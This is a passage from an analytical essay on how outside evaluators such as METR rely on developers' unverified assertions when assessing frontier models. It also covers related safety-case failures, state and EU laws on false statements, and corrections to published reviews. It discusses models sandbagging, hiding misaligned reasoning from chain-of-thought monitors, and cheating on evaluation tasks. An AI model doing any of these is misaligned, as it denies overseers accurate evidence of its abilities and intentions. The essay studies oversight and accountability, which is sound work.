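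The layout of the table for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly supports this complaint. METR lists its five key assumptions in the left column and OpenAI's assertions in the right. Because every assumption has something beside it, a reader skimming the table could easily take the right column for proof, although METR had verified none of its nine entries. Adding a tenth unverified entry would make the table look more impressive. The last assumption looks as well supported as the rest, even though readers learn from the entry beside it only that OpenAI had shared confidential information.

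In METR's defence, the heading of the right column calls the entries assertions, and the warning is directly beneath them. If METR had published only its verdict, the conclusion would have depended on the same nine statements, but nobody outside the two organisations could have counted them or objected that "drastically" leaves room for a 50% improvement. The table is a good guide only for someone who reads it closely, which is a reason to change its layout but not to withdraw it.

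A list also directs attention to the premises it contains and away from others. METR's table has an entry on the model's ability to sandbag, but its only information on the model's inclination to do so is what OpenAI said about training. OpenAI's system card reports that Apollo Research tested the same model and found higher rates of strategic sandbagging than in GPT-5 on specific tasks. Apollo also found the model's overall ability and tendency to scheme comparable to other recent models', and judged that it probably could not cause catastrophic harm by scheming. The sandbagging result therefore doesn't refute METR's conclusion, but it is relevant to whether METR's tests showed the model's full ability, and METR's report doesn't mention it.

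Here the list partly makes up for what it omits. METR stated its assumption that the model's ability to sandbag had not jumped sharply, so a reader who comes across Apollo's result can see which part of the argument it bears on. A bare statement that risk was low would have given her no reason to connect the two. But she would have to read both documents and already know that inclination matters as well as ability, since a list can't prompt readers to look for a premise that its compiler never considered.

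Familiar wording may also hide conditions, because readers who have learned to skip a note would miss a change in it. METR's footnotes about OpenAI's right of approval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and, seven months later, for GPT-5.6 Sol are nearly identical. In the first, METR says that it can freely publish parts of the evaluation that depended only on "access that is now public". In the second, "access" has become "information". The edit could be trivial, or it could narrow what METR may publish, since a model can be open to the public while details of how OpenAI built it stay secret.

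Reusing the note's standard wording, rather than rewriting it each time, makes such changes easier to find for anyone who compares the two texts. It is also unclear whether repetition causes people to skip the note. eWEEK and The Decoder both left out OpenAI's right of approval in 2026, but they may have had no room for it.

The argument that publication opens an evaluator's reasoning to criticism is weakest when the evaluator withholds the content. METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol briefly mentions that OpenAI answered a questionnaire, but does not include the answers. Outsiders would not otherwise know that these answers exist, and can now ask for them. But they can't identify a weak premise in answers they haven't seen, so the mention does not expose METR's reasoning to criticism as the earlier table did. It may even reassure readers, because it suggests that METR asked the right questions and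 received satisfactory replies.

Critics tend to use whatever detail they find in a document. The newsletter post *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max* quotes Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, who asked why the company had not waited a few more days so that Irregular, another outside tester, could try compaction. He also wanted results from a version of the model without trained refusals. Both objections are precise enough for OpenAI to answer or act on. The post raises no comparable objection to OpenAI's assurances about training, and its readers could not have raised one from the card, because OpenAI had reduced nine limited assertions to a single confident sentence.

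That sentence is also the clearest example of the concealment that critics of such lists describe. Most of the other retellings omitted OpenAI's assertions, but OpenAI presented them as a reason for confidence. A developer can do this with any assumption list, because saying that it answered the evaluator's questions sounds reassuring no matter how good the answers were.

### The Nimrod safety case

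A document of this kind can do serious damage when its writers already believe the conclusion, as one aircraft accident shows. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

Between 2001 and 2005, BAE Systems worked with a team at the Ministry of Defence to prepare a safety case for the Nimrod, which was meant to identify the aircraft's hazards and show that each was under control. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and so treated the work as a matter of completing documents. He concluded that a competent safety case would have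 identified the danger of fuel catching fire near a hot air duct, and that the aircraft would not have been lost.

Nobody tested the most important premise in the exercise, which was that the aircraft was safe. That belief also affected how everything else was treated, since people who are sure that an aircraft is safe have little reason to pursue an unanswered question about a particular pipe. BAE Systems produced documents that looked careful but left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and a further 30% "unclassified". It did not disclose the scale of this to its customer at the meeting where it presented the work as complete. QinetiQ supported the approval of the safety case without reading BAE Systems' reports.

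METR also relied on past experience when it judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly by its resemblance to earlier models, but it tested the new model first and admitted that its evidence about deception was weak. The Ministry's position is closer to that of a reader who sees an independent evaluator's name in a developer's document and assumes that the evaluator has checked everything necessary, as the Ministry could assume of QinetiQ.

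The case is therefore as much an argument against secrecy about unfinished work as against paperwork. BAE Systems' own records showed which hazards it had left unresolved. If the company had told the meeting that these made up about 70% of all the hazards, the Ministry's staff would have had a specific reason to refuse approval, even if they still believed the aircraft was safe.

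## Does naming the developer as the source make it answerable?

An assumption list can make a developer accountable in three ways. It can identify the developer as the source of a statement. It can make the developer answerable, so that someone can require the developer to explain a mistake. It can also expose the developer to a sanction, such as a fine.

OpenAI asserted that it had given METR any tool known to drastically improve GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's performance. Nothing suggests that this was false. But if OpenAI's engineers had already had a tool that doubled the model's time horizon and hadn't shared it, METR's worst case for April 2026 would, by simple scaling, have risen from 13 hours and 25 minutes to almost 27 hours, well above its 20-hour ceiling. What consequences would OpenAI have faced?

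### Whose statement is it?

METR headed the right column of its table "Summarized assertion from OpenAI", so readers know which company to ask. They do not know exactly what OpenAI said, because the entries are METR's summaries, or who said it, because METR named no OpenAI employee or team as the author of the answers. OpenAI could reply that its full answer mentioned the tool, or defined "drastically" in a way that excluded it, and only someone with the original answers could check.

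OpenAI's right to approve the report makes such a reply less convincing. The company's communications and legal staff read the table before METR published it, so they could have objected to any assertion that misrepresented OpenAI's position. Their approval is weaker than a signature, though, because they may have checked only for trade secrets.

The lack of a named person also matters because knowledge of training methods, internal tools and security is spread across a large company, and whoever fills in a questionnaire may know only part of it. An executive who has to sign the answers has a personal reason to ask the engineers first. If nobody signs, nobody is responsible for finding out, and the company can later say, perhaps truthfully, that the person who answered did not know.

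Anthropic wrote and published its risk reports itself, so their claims are easier to attribute to it, and a critic can quote its exact words. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR published none of OpenAI's answers, so readers have no statement to hold OpenAI to.

If the engineers' tool were discovered, OpenAI would find it hardest to justify the unqualified statement in its own system card that METR "is not missing key information".

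### Who could demand an explanation?

METR's report mentions no agreement that OpenAI would correct an answer that proved false, tell METR if circumstances changed, or reply to later questions, though the two organisations may have agreed to some of this privately. If METR asked about the missing tool, OpenAI would have good reasons to reply, including its reputation and its interest in future evaluations, but it would break no published commitment by refusing. Developers sometimes explain their errors anyway, as Anthropic did when it told METR that one of its five surveyed employees had never directly answered a question.

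METR would also need to be free to tell the public what it had learned. METR says in a note on independence at the top of the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report that it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal team "required review and approval" because OpenAI had shared sensitive information.

According to a footnote, METR thought it very reasonable for a developer to check that a report did not accidentally reveal intellectual property. It had an "informal understanding" with OpenAI that this was the purpose of the review and that OpenAI was not approving conclusions about safety or risk.

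METR says OpenAI kept to this understanding. In a serious dispute, however, OpenAI's legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information would matter more. In another case, the gpt-oss review, OpenAI used its right of approval to request an edit.

If METR had learned about the engineers' tool from confidential material, a statement that OpenAI had misled METR would probably have depended on non-public information, so OpenAI could have blocked its publication. If METR had instead tested the public model with a similar tool of its own, it could have published the higher score freely. So METR might have been able to show that its original estimate was too low, but not to say that OpenAI had known.

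METR was therefore right to warn readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It also defended the arrangement as an excellent step forward, because it let METR and OpenAI try out the content and mechanics of outside evaluation without the friction of formal oversight.

This defence is strongest when the work is an experiment. In November 2025, METR called the work a "pilot". In the corresponding sentence of its June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR called it an "evaluation", though it still described the arrangement as prototyping. An informal arrangement makes sense while both sides are learning what questions to ask, but it becomes harder to justify as developers come to cite such evaluations routinely in their system cards. The terms METR agreed with Anthropic in October 2026 address part of the problem, since METR no longer needs Anthropic's prior approval to publish.

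### When would a false assertion break the law?

Three American states have passed laws against certain false statements by developers of the most advanced models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It bars them from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, from misleading anyone about whether they are following their own published safety frameworks.

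The law does not specify to whom the developer must make the statement. Its wording could cover a private answer to an evaluator as well as a public claim, although a court might read it more narrowly. The law was not yet in force when OpenAI made its assertions about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, but it was in force when OpenAI updated its answers for GPT-5.6 Sol.

If OpenAI had given its answer about tools in 2026, California's Attorney General would first have to show that the answer concerned catastrophic risk or its management. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious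 crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

Rogue replication, one of METR's two routes to disaster, fits this definition fairly well because the model evades control. The other route, automated AI research, is not on the list. A false answer that affected only METR's conclusion about automated research might therefore fall outside the law, unless the Attorney General could connect it to one of the listed harms. OpenAI could also argue that a statement about testing tools concerns measurement, not risk. That argument would be harder to make about its assertion that humans oversee the model's security-critical work, which is plainly about managing risk.

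The Attorney General would next have to show that the falsehood was material. It probably would be if it concerned a tool that took METR's projection above its ceiling, but probably not if the tool added ten minutes to the time horizon.

The law then makes an exception for a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". An employee who had asked the relevant engineers and received a wrong answer would probably meet both conditions. An employee who guessed might be acting in good faith, but a court could still find it unreasonable to answer without asking anyone. The exception therefore gives companies some incentive to investigate before answering an evaluator. It also covers many of the most misleading mistakes, because an honest, reasonable error can distort a risk assessment as much as a lie.

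An analysis by the California State Assembly lists this exception among the amendments that narrowed the bill. The amendments also reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, according to another analysis prepared for the California Legislature. Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty, and only from a large developer. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and the share is smaller for bigger companies. The publicity from a lawsuit would probably cost a large developer more than the penalty.

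The Attorney General also has to find out about the false answer. An evaluator under a non-disclosure agreement may not be free to report it. The law protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General about a violation, and it forbids contracts that would stop them. Amendments removed contractors from this protection, and METR's staff are not the developer's employees. The person best able to report a false answer safely is therefore probably someone inside the company who knew the truth and learned what the company had told METR.

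The law is easier to enforce against public statements. A large developer must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as this report. If a developer claimed in its card that an evaluator had received all key information when it had not, the Attorney General could quote the developer's own words. The developer could still rely on the good-faith exception, but it could not argue that the evaluator had summarised its words badly.

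### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will have almost the same prohibition and exception from 1 January 2027. Its maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. An amendment reduced the maximums from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

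The amendment also changed which falsehoods the Act prohibits. The earlier version, as the National Law Review describes it, barred developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in documents they produced under the Act. A private answer to METR would not normally have been such a document. The present version is not limited to those documents and does not require proof that the company knew its statement was false, so it is more likely to cover a false answer on an evaluator's checklist. It no longer mentions omissions, so it is less clear about an answer that leaves something out, although a half-truth can still be misleading.

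New York can penalise a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to correct false information in the disclosure statement it must file with the state. But the Act requires this statement mainly to identify the company, its offices, its principal owners and its contacts. The Act contains no comparable daily penalty for a wrong statement about how the developer trained a model.

The Act also gives no private person a right to sue over a violation. It preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else may be responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or critical safety incident. In principle, a developer could make this argument about an evaluator who had published a reassuring conclusion. The evaluator could answer it more easily if it had clearly stated what it did not check.

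Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in July 2026, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). The act has the same rule on false statements and the same maximum penalties as New York's law, but from January 2028 it also requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first American law to require such audits.

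The auditor has to assess whether the developer complied with the section of the Act that covers its safety framework, transparency reports and risk summaries. That section also contains the rule against false statements, so an auditor could reasonably ask to see what the developer told outside evaluators about catastrophic risk and compare it with internal records. METR had no such right when it sent OpenAI its checklist.

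The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. It may make the auditor read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must report any material departures from the requirements, describe its methods and the kind of information it saw, and name everyone who worked on the audit. The lead auditor must sign the report. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

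These rules would address several weaknesses of the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max list, because an identifiable person would certify the result after seeing records that could contradict the company's answers. But that person would be the auditor. The Act does not require an executive of the developer to sign the underlying statements, though the auditor must assess how the company appoints and empowers the senior staff responsible for compliance. The audit also covers compliance with the law, not the safety of the model, so a developer could faithfully follow a weak safety framework and receive a good report.

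### Statements to European authorities

The European Union's AI Act more directly addresses what developers tell regulators. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model for intentionally or negligently supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a Commission request. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

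This sanction is much heavier than those in the American laws, but it applies only to replies to the Commission, so it doesn't cover a company's answers to a private evaluator's checklist. If the Commission later requested the same information and the company repeated the false answer, the rule would apply.

| Law | False statements covered | Could it cover a private answer to an evaluator? | Maximum penalty |
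|---|---|---|---|
| California, Senate Bill 53 | About catastrophic risk, its management or a large developer's safety framework | Possibly, because the law names no audience | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same, from January 2027 | Possibly, for the same reason | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, Safety Measures Act | The same | Possibly; from 2028 an auditor could look for it | $1 million, then $3 million |
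| European Union, AI Act, Article 101 | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies to the Commission | No, unless the company repeats it to the Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

None of the three state laws requires a developer to answer an evaluator's questions, so a company can avoid the risk of making a false statement about its training methods by saying nothing about them. A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objected that the California rule gives companies an incentive to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith should reduce that incentive, but a cautious lawyer might still advise a company to decline METR's checklist or to add more qualifiers like "known" and "directly" to its answers. Liability for false answers works best when someone also has a right to receive answers, as the auditor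 in Illinois will.

### Does disclosure move the blame away from the checker?

Publishing the source of a premise might protect the evaluator more than it exposes the developer. Financial auditors have faced a similar question. American auditors now describe "critical audit matters" in their reports. These are the parts of an audit that required especially difficult or subjective judgment, such as valuing a company's property when the value depended on its managers' uncertain forecasts.

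When the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of American public companies, proposed this change, many auditors feared it would bring them more lawsuits. The University of Texas at Austin's *New 'Critical Audit Matters' Serve as Warning for Investors* (2016) describes research suggesting that the disclosure could instead reduce the risk of litigation, because it served as an implied disclaimer of the auditor's responsibility for the area concerned. Investors who had been warned that a figure was uncertain had less reason to blame the auditor if it proved wrong.

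Portland State University's *New Study Highlights Practical Implications of ASC 205-40 for Auditors* reports a similar result but gives a different reason. The study concerned warnings that a company might be unable to stay in business. The company's managers must assess that risk, and its auditor must then review their assessment. When auditors disclosed a relevant critical audit matter, users were less likely to blame them for a bad outcome, because they believed the auditor had taken the necessary steps to deal with the risk.

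In one experiment, however, jurors judged auditors more negligent when the audit report had disclosed a critical audit matter related to the later misstatement. Explaining "reasonable assurance" to jurors (roughly, that an audit gives high but not absolute confidence) reduced this effect, because they then thought the auditors had had less control over the misstatement.

These results are less contradictory than they look. A disclosure tells people that the auditor knew about a problem. They may conclude that the auditor warned them, worked hard on the problem, or should have caught the error. Which conclusion they draw seems to depend partly on how much control they think the auditor had.

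On that reasoning, METR would probably escape most of the blame for a false assertion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, because it warned readers that it had not verified the assertions and had no access to the records that would have exposed a false one. A belief that METR had taken the necessary steps should protect it less. An auditor examines a critical audit matter before disclosing it, whereas METR listed the assertions because it could not examine them properly, so a reader who credited it with checking them would have misunderstood the list.

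The comparison has other limits. Auditors of public companies give a formal opinion on the accounts, and people who lose money can sue them, whereas METR doesn't certify anything. A juror deciding whether an auditor should compensate an investor also faces a different question from an official deciding whether to trust an evaluator again.

More importantly, these findings measure only blame for the auditor, so they do not show that the blame the auditor avoids falls on the company whose figures were wrong. Some of it may fall on the investor, who is supposed to have read the warning, or on nobody. The findings are therefore better evidence that assumption lists protect evaluators than that they make developers accountable.

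Evaluators can also use disclosure to protect themselves. In the article from Portland State University, the researcher recommends these disclosures to auditors as a "strategic tool" for reducing their liability. An evaluator with the same motive would list every premise it could think of, important or not, so that it could point to the relevant one after any failure. That list would be less useful to readers than a short one identifying the premises most likely to change the conclusion.

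### Declining to vouch, or lending credibility?

An evaluator can reasonably refuse responsibility for facts it had no means of checking. METR could not inspect OpenAI's training records, so holding it responsible for a false statement about them would be unfair. It might also be harmful, because an evaluator that had to guarantee every answer would have reason to stop asking questions. Its conclusions would then rest on the same premises, but nobody would have stated them. OpenAI knew whether its answers were true and could check them more easily than anyone else.

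The opposing view is that an evaluator does more than pass on what a company told it. METR used OpenAI's assertions to support a conclusion that risk was low, which it published under its own name. OpenAI could have posted the same nine statements on its website, where readers would have treated them as a company's claims about its own product. Once METR had relied on them, OpenAI could cite in its system card an evaluation that rested partly on its own assurances. OpenAI gained some of METR's credibility, while METR disclaimed responsibility for the statements and readers could identify OpenAI as their source only through METR's summary.

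Both views are partly right, though how far each applies differs between METR's two reports on OpenAI. METR warned that it had only assumed OpenAI's assertions about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were true, which lends them little credibility, at least with readers who reach the warning. OpenAI was mainly responsible for turning the assumption into an endorsement in its system card.

In its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR went further by crediting OpenAI with good safety practices, including not training against the reasoning traces, without saying that it was taking OpenAI's word for them. An evaluator that praises a company for a practice is vouching to some extent that the company follows it, whatever the evaluator's footnote says about oversight. If OpenAI had been training against the traces, readers could fairly have asked both METR and OpenAI why they had said otherwise.

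## What happens when a premise proves false or goes out of date?

A conditional conclusion should be easy to correct. Suppose the evaluator in the invented case wrote that, assuming the developer had handed over its best tools, the model could not break into a defended network. Someone then discovers the tool that raises the score from 12 to 45. The evaluator should be able to find every conclusion that used the premise about tools, withdraw it or argue for it again without the premise, and tell the people who read the original. A withdrawn conclusion may still be true, and the evaluator could restore it in a sentence if the tool turned out to make little difference.

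Readers of METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max can partly work out for themselves which conclusions a false assertion would affect, because METR refers back to its table of assertions at several points where it relies on them. If OpenAI admitted that it had penalised misaligned reasoning in the traces, a reader could follow the reference to the discussion of sandbagging and see that the 81 transcripts had lost much of their value as evidence, while the model's failures on long software projects still counted. Readers could not do this for GPT-5.6 Sol, because METR published none of OpenAI's answers.

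Someone also has to discover that a premise is false and report it. METR's published reports on OpenAI's models do not assign that job to anyone, so it matters who has done it in practice.

### Corrections before publication

One correction concerned the model METR was testing. METR received a second checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 7 November 2025 and learned on 11 November that it would be the final one. A day later, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR states that it collected its results after this notice, except where it clearly refers to an early checkpoint.

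This rule lets readers find the older evidence, which includes three of the five attempts at each of the two long software projects and 11 of the 31 RE-Bench transcripts. METR also used failed runs by an earlier checkpoint to look for faulty tasks. A reader who distrusts the early checkpoint can set all this aside and still have two failed attempts at each project and the main measurement of the time horizon. But METR did not say what the bug was or how far the scores moved when it repeated the tests, so readers can't judge how much a similar bug could distort the results if nobody noticed it.

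The bug also raises a question about two of OpenAI's assertions in the table, which concern METR's results: that the results fitted the growth in training compute, and that OpenAI knew of nothing that directly contradicted them. METR received OpenAI's most critical answers on 10 November, before it collected the results in its report. OpenAI could have updated both assertions after METR shared its preliminary report on 14 November, but METR did not say whether OpenAI had done so.

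Anthropic had made a more serious correction a little earlier, during METR's review of its sabotage report between August and October 2025. In its answers to METR's checklist, Anthropic first indicated that it had put a negligible amount of training pressure on the model's reasoning traces. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure "may not have been negligible", and revised some sections of its report.

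METR took the corrected answer into account in its own assessment. Anthropic had argued that a model could hide deceptive motives effectively only if it devised its strategy without written reasoning, which Anthropic thought very unlikely. METR objected that a model might learn in training to leave misaligned goals out of its reasoning, especially under the pressure that Anthropic had now acknowledged. It rated this a significant issue and only "mostly" agreed with Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. It still agreed that the risk of sabotage was low, mainly because of experience with earlier models and Claude Opus 4's limited abilities.

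This is close to how a correction should work. It began with a follow-up question, whereas METR's interview with one employee had revealed no substantial inconsistency. METR had also asked Anthropic to let its staff read the company's answers, which would have given anyone who knew an answer was wrong a chance to object. Anthropic (2025) called the outside review a pilot of "a potential future accountability process". The correction is good evidence that such a process is valuable, though METR could not publish either version of the answer.

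### Two versions of a review

METR records changes in a developer's argument more formally. On 25 February 2026, it sent Anthropic a draft of its review of the Claude Opus 4.6 sabotage report, and on 3 March it received a revised report. METR (2026) then published a review of each version and recommended that readers use the review of the version it originally received.

An appendix to the second review lists the issues METR removed: two significant, six minor, and one that private correspondence had already resolved. One of the significant issues concerned Anthropic's claim that its standard training was relatively unlikely to produce dangerous misaligned goals. METR had objected that Anthropic's argument dealt mainly with reinforcement learning, although such goals might also arise in earlier stages of training. METR "mostly" agreed with the claim in its February review and agreed without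 that qualification in March. The overall conclusion stayed the same.

METR kept both versions, so readers can see which criticisms Anthropic answered. Publishing only the second would have made Anthropic's original argument look stronger than it was.

METR also promised another review if the public version of Anthropic's report contained changes that materially affected METR's opinions. It made the same promise in May about its review of the section on automated research. The promise is useful but narrow, because it applies only if Anthropic changes the text of a particular report. If Anthropic disclosed an important fact in some other document, METR could revise its review but would not have promised to.

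A review can also go out of date without any premise proving false. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers only Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR's original review dealt with the report as it stood on 27 April. By then Anthropic had published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which it called its most capable model. METR said that its review did not apply to Mythos Preview, so readers could tell that its agreement about low risk no longer covered Anthropic's strongest model.

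### Reasoning traces exposed to graders

After METR had finished its reviews of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, Anthropic disclosed a training error that had affected the model. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported in a risk update on Mythos Preview that a technical error had exposed about 8% of reasoning traces to the reward function, which scores the model during training. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic had already disclosed a separate error, in fewer than 0.01% of samples, in the Opus 4.6 system card.

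Such exposure makes the traces less trustworthy and can also make a developer's honest answer false. Redwood guessed that many groups at Anthropic had built training environments in parallel, and that nobody was responsible for making sure they all hid the reasoning from the graders. If so, an employee who relied on company policy to answer a checklist would have been wrong without knowing it.

The larger error should have been easy to find. Redwood suggested reading 100 random examples of what the graders received. If 8% of all samples were faulty and the reader could recognise the fault, the chance of missing it would be about one in 4,000. The same check would have had only about a 1% chance of finding an error that affected 0.01% of samples.

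METR should have reconsidered Anthropic's statement that, among the exceptions it knew of, none involved an apparent active attempt to hide what was happening from a monitor that could read the model's reasoning. That statement is less reassuring if training may have taught the model to keep its reasoning presentable. METR's overall conclusion depended less on the reasoning traces. It drew partly on weeks of public use without a major incident, and Redwood thought that Anthropic did not rely much on the traces for the claims in its risk report. METR could probably still have argued for the same conclusion, with somewhat less confidence in the alignment assessment.

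OpenAI later found a similar problem. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, OpenAI built a system to detect this kind of training, scanned earlier runs with it, and found that graders had seen the reasoning of some recent models during training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader was used on 1.5% of training attempts.

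OpenAI then tried to show that the traces were still informative. It found no easily measured effect of the exposure on the graders' scores. A measure of how well monitors could read the models' behaviour from their reasoning also stayed fairly constant. OpenAI retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found that this measure did not change, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. It still thought there was perhaps a 3% chance that the exposure had taught them to stop mentioning something alarming, such as a desire for power. A grader might have punished such remarks too rarely for any of OpenAI's measurements to show it. Redwood also noted that OpenAI had left out the scale of the training because it was commercially sensitive. It added that the case would not convince a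 reader who assumed OpenAI had reported its evidence selectively. The new argument therefore also depended on premises that readers had to accept on OpenAI's word.

None of this proves that OpenAI's assertion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was false. Redwood named only the two GPT-5.4 models, and OpenAI had said that the earlier model was under no direct pressure to hide misaligned reasoning. The next step would be to ask what the scan found for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In June 2026 METR credited OpenAI with refraining from training against the reasoning traces and did not mention the accidental exposure. That may be a fair description of OpenAI's policy, or of how it trained GPT-5.6 Sol, but it is unclear which METR meant.

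No external evaluator is known to have revised a published report in response to either disclosure. METR's two reviews of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report date from early March, before the disclosure about Mythos Preview, and neither discusses the exposure of reasoning to graders. Redwood's own post about Anthropic is a small example of the problem. In it, Redwood applauded OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping its models' reasoning out of training. The praise was still there in August 2026, although Redwood had reviewed OpenAI's disclosure separately.

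Developers and evaluators tend to put corrections in their next document. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), for example, lists a section on exposing reasoning to grading in Anthropic's August 2026 report. Readers of the newest report will learn about the problem, but those who follow a link to an older review may not.

A dated note in the old document would help, and Anthropic already adds such notes to its system cards. Anthropic corrected the Mythos Preview card one day after publishing it, so that its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside evaluator, matched the latest version of Eleos's report. Anthropic also amended its card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within two days, partly because it had named the wrong effort setting for one test result. These corrections were mostly minor, but they show that it is practical to amend a published document and tell readers.

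### The forecast for April 2026

METR concluded that OpenAI's models after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would pose low risk, but that conclusion expired on 19 May 2026, six months after publication. METR's worst case for April, if trends held, was a time horizon of 13 hours and 25 minutes.

The forecast covered models that OpenAI might be using internally, and METR had allowed for such a model to exist 60 days before release. GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore a reasonable test of the forecast. METR published its post on that model on 26 June, and 60 days earlier was 27 April.

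METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol when counting cheating as failure, as the original forecast did. This is below the worst case, but the confidence interval extends to 40 hours, and METR's other two estimates, which treat the cheating differently, are far above any figure in the forecast.

METR also changed its test in January 2026, increasing the task suite from 170 tasks to 228 and revising many of the old ones. This raised GPT-5's estimated time horizon by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. Raising the forecast by the same percentages would put its worst case between 14 hours 54 minutes and 20 hours 48 minutes on the new suite.

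| Figure | Developer | Task suite | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case for April 2026 | OpenAI | Old | 13h 25m |
| The same, raised by 11% to 55% | OpenAI | New, approximately | 14h 54m to 20h 48m |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | OpenAI | New | 11.3h |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts excluded | OpenAI | New | 71h |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | OpenAI | New | Over 270h |
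| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | New | 11h 59m |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Anthropic | New | At least 16h |

OpenAI's public models from earlier in the year also seem to have stayed within the forecast, allowing for the change of suite. METR added GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 between 4 February and 10 April, according to the update log in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It did not warn that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable until 8 May, when it added Claude Mythos Preview. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that none of the three OpenAI models had exceeded 16 hours.

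The warning points to a deeper problem with the forecast. Even with its new suite, METR could not reliably have confirmed that a model had passed 20 hours. In November, METR had estimated the longest time horizon its old suite could measure by combining the best result on each task from any model. That limit was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the tasks METR suspected were faulty. METR's worst case was therefore already near the limit, and its ceiling of 20 hours was beyond it. The new suite has more than twice as many tasks that take a person eight hours or longer, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31 tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

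METR calculated its worst case for OpenAI from that company's past growth, so results from two Anthropic models cannot refute it. Still, Claude Opus 4.6 came within an hour and a half of the worst case by February, and Mythos Preview exceeded the original figure by May. After adjustment for the new suite, Mythos Preview may have been above or below the worst case, since 16 hours is only a lower limit. A reader who applied the forecast to the whole industry would have had much less protection than "worst case" suggests.

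### Did the trend hold?

The answer depends on which trend METR meant. In November it mentioned a doubling time of seven months and a more recent one of four. Starting from 2 hours 42 minutes on 20 September 2025, 60 days before the report, those rates give about 5 hours 50 minutes and 9 hours 20 minutes by 27 April. GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.3 hours is equivalent to 7 to 10 hours on the old suite, if the same adjustments apply. On that estimate, OpenAI's progress was about as fast as METR had expected.

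The worst case required the time horizon to double roughly every three months from the same starting point, which was an extreme assumption in November. By the end of January, METR estimated that the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days on its new task suite, compared with 109 days on the old one. The change of tasks explains part of the difference, and these figures cover leading models from several developers, not just OpenAI. Still, METR's central estimate of the recent rate of frontier progress was now close to its earlier worst case for OpenAI.

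METR never said how large a departure would count as a break in the trend. If an OpenAI model had reached 25 hours in April, METR could have said that its condition had failed, a critic could have said that METR had underestimated an existing trend, and nothing in the November report would have settled the disagreement. METR acknowledged that it had been making such forecasts for only about eight months and hoped to work with developers on ways to catch breaks early.

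The forecast's starting figure has changed too. METR's January table lists GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 173 minutes on the old suite, up from 162 in the November report, and doesn't explain the difference. Scaling the worst case in proportion would raise it to about 14 hours 20 minutes, too small a change to matter. In March METR also corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. The November report still gave the original figure in April 2026, with no note about either change.

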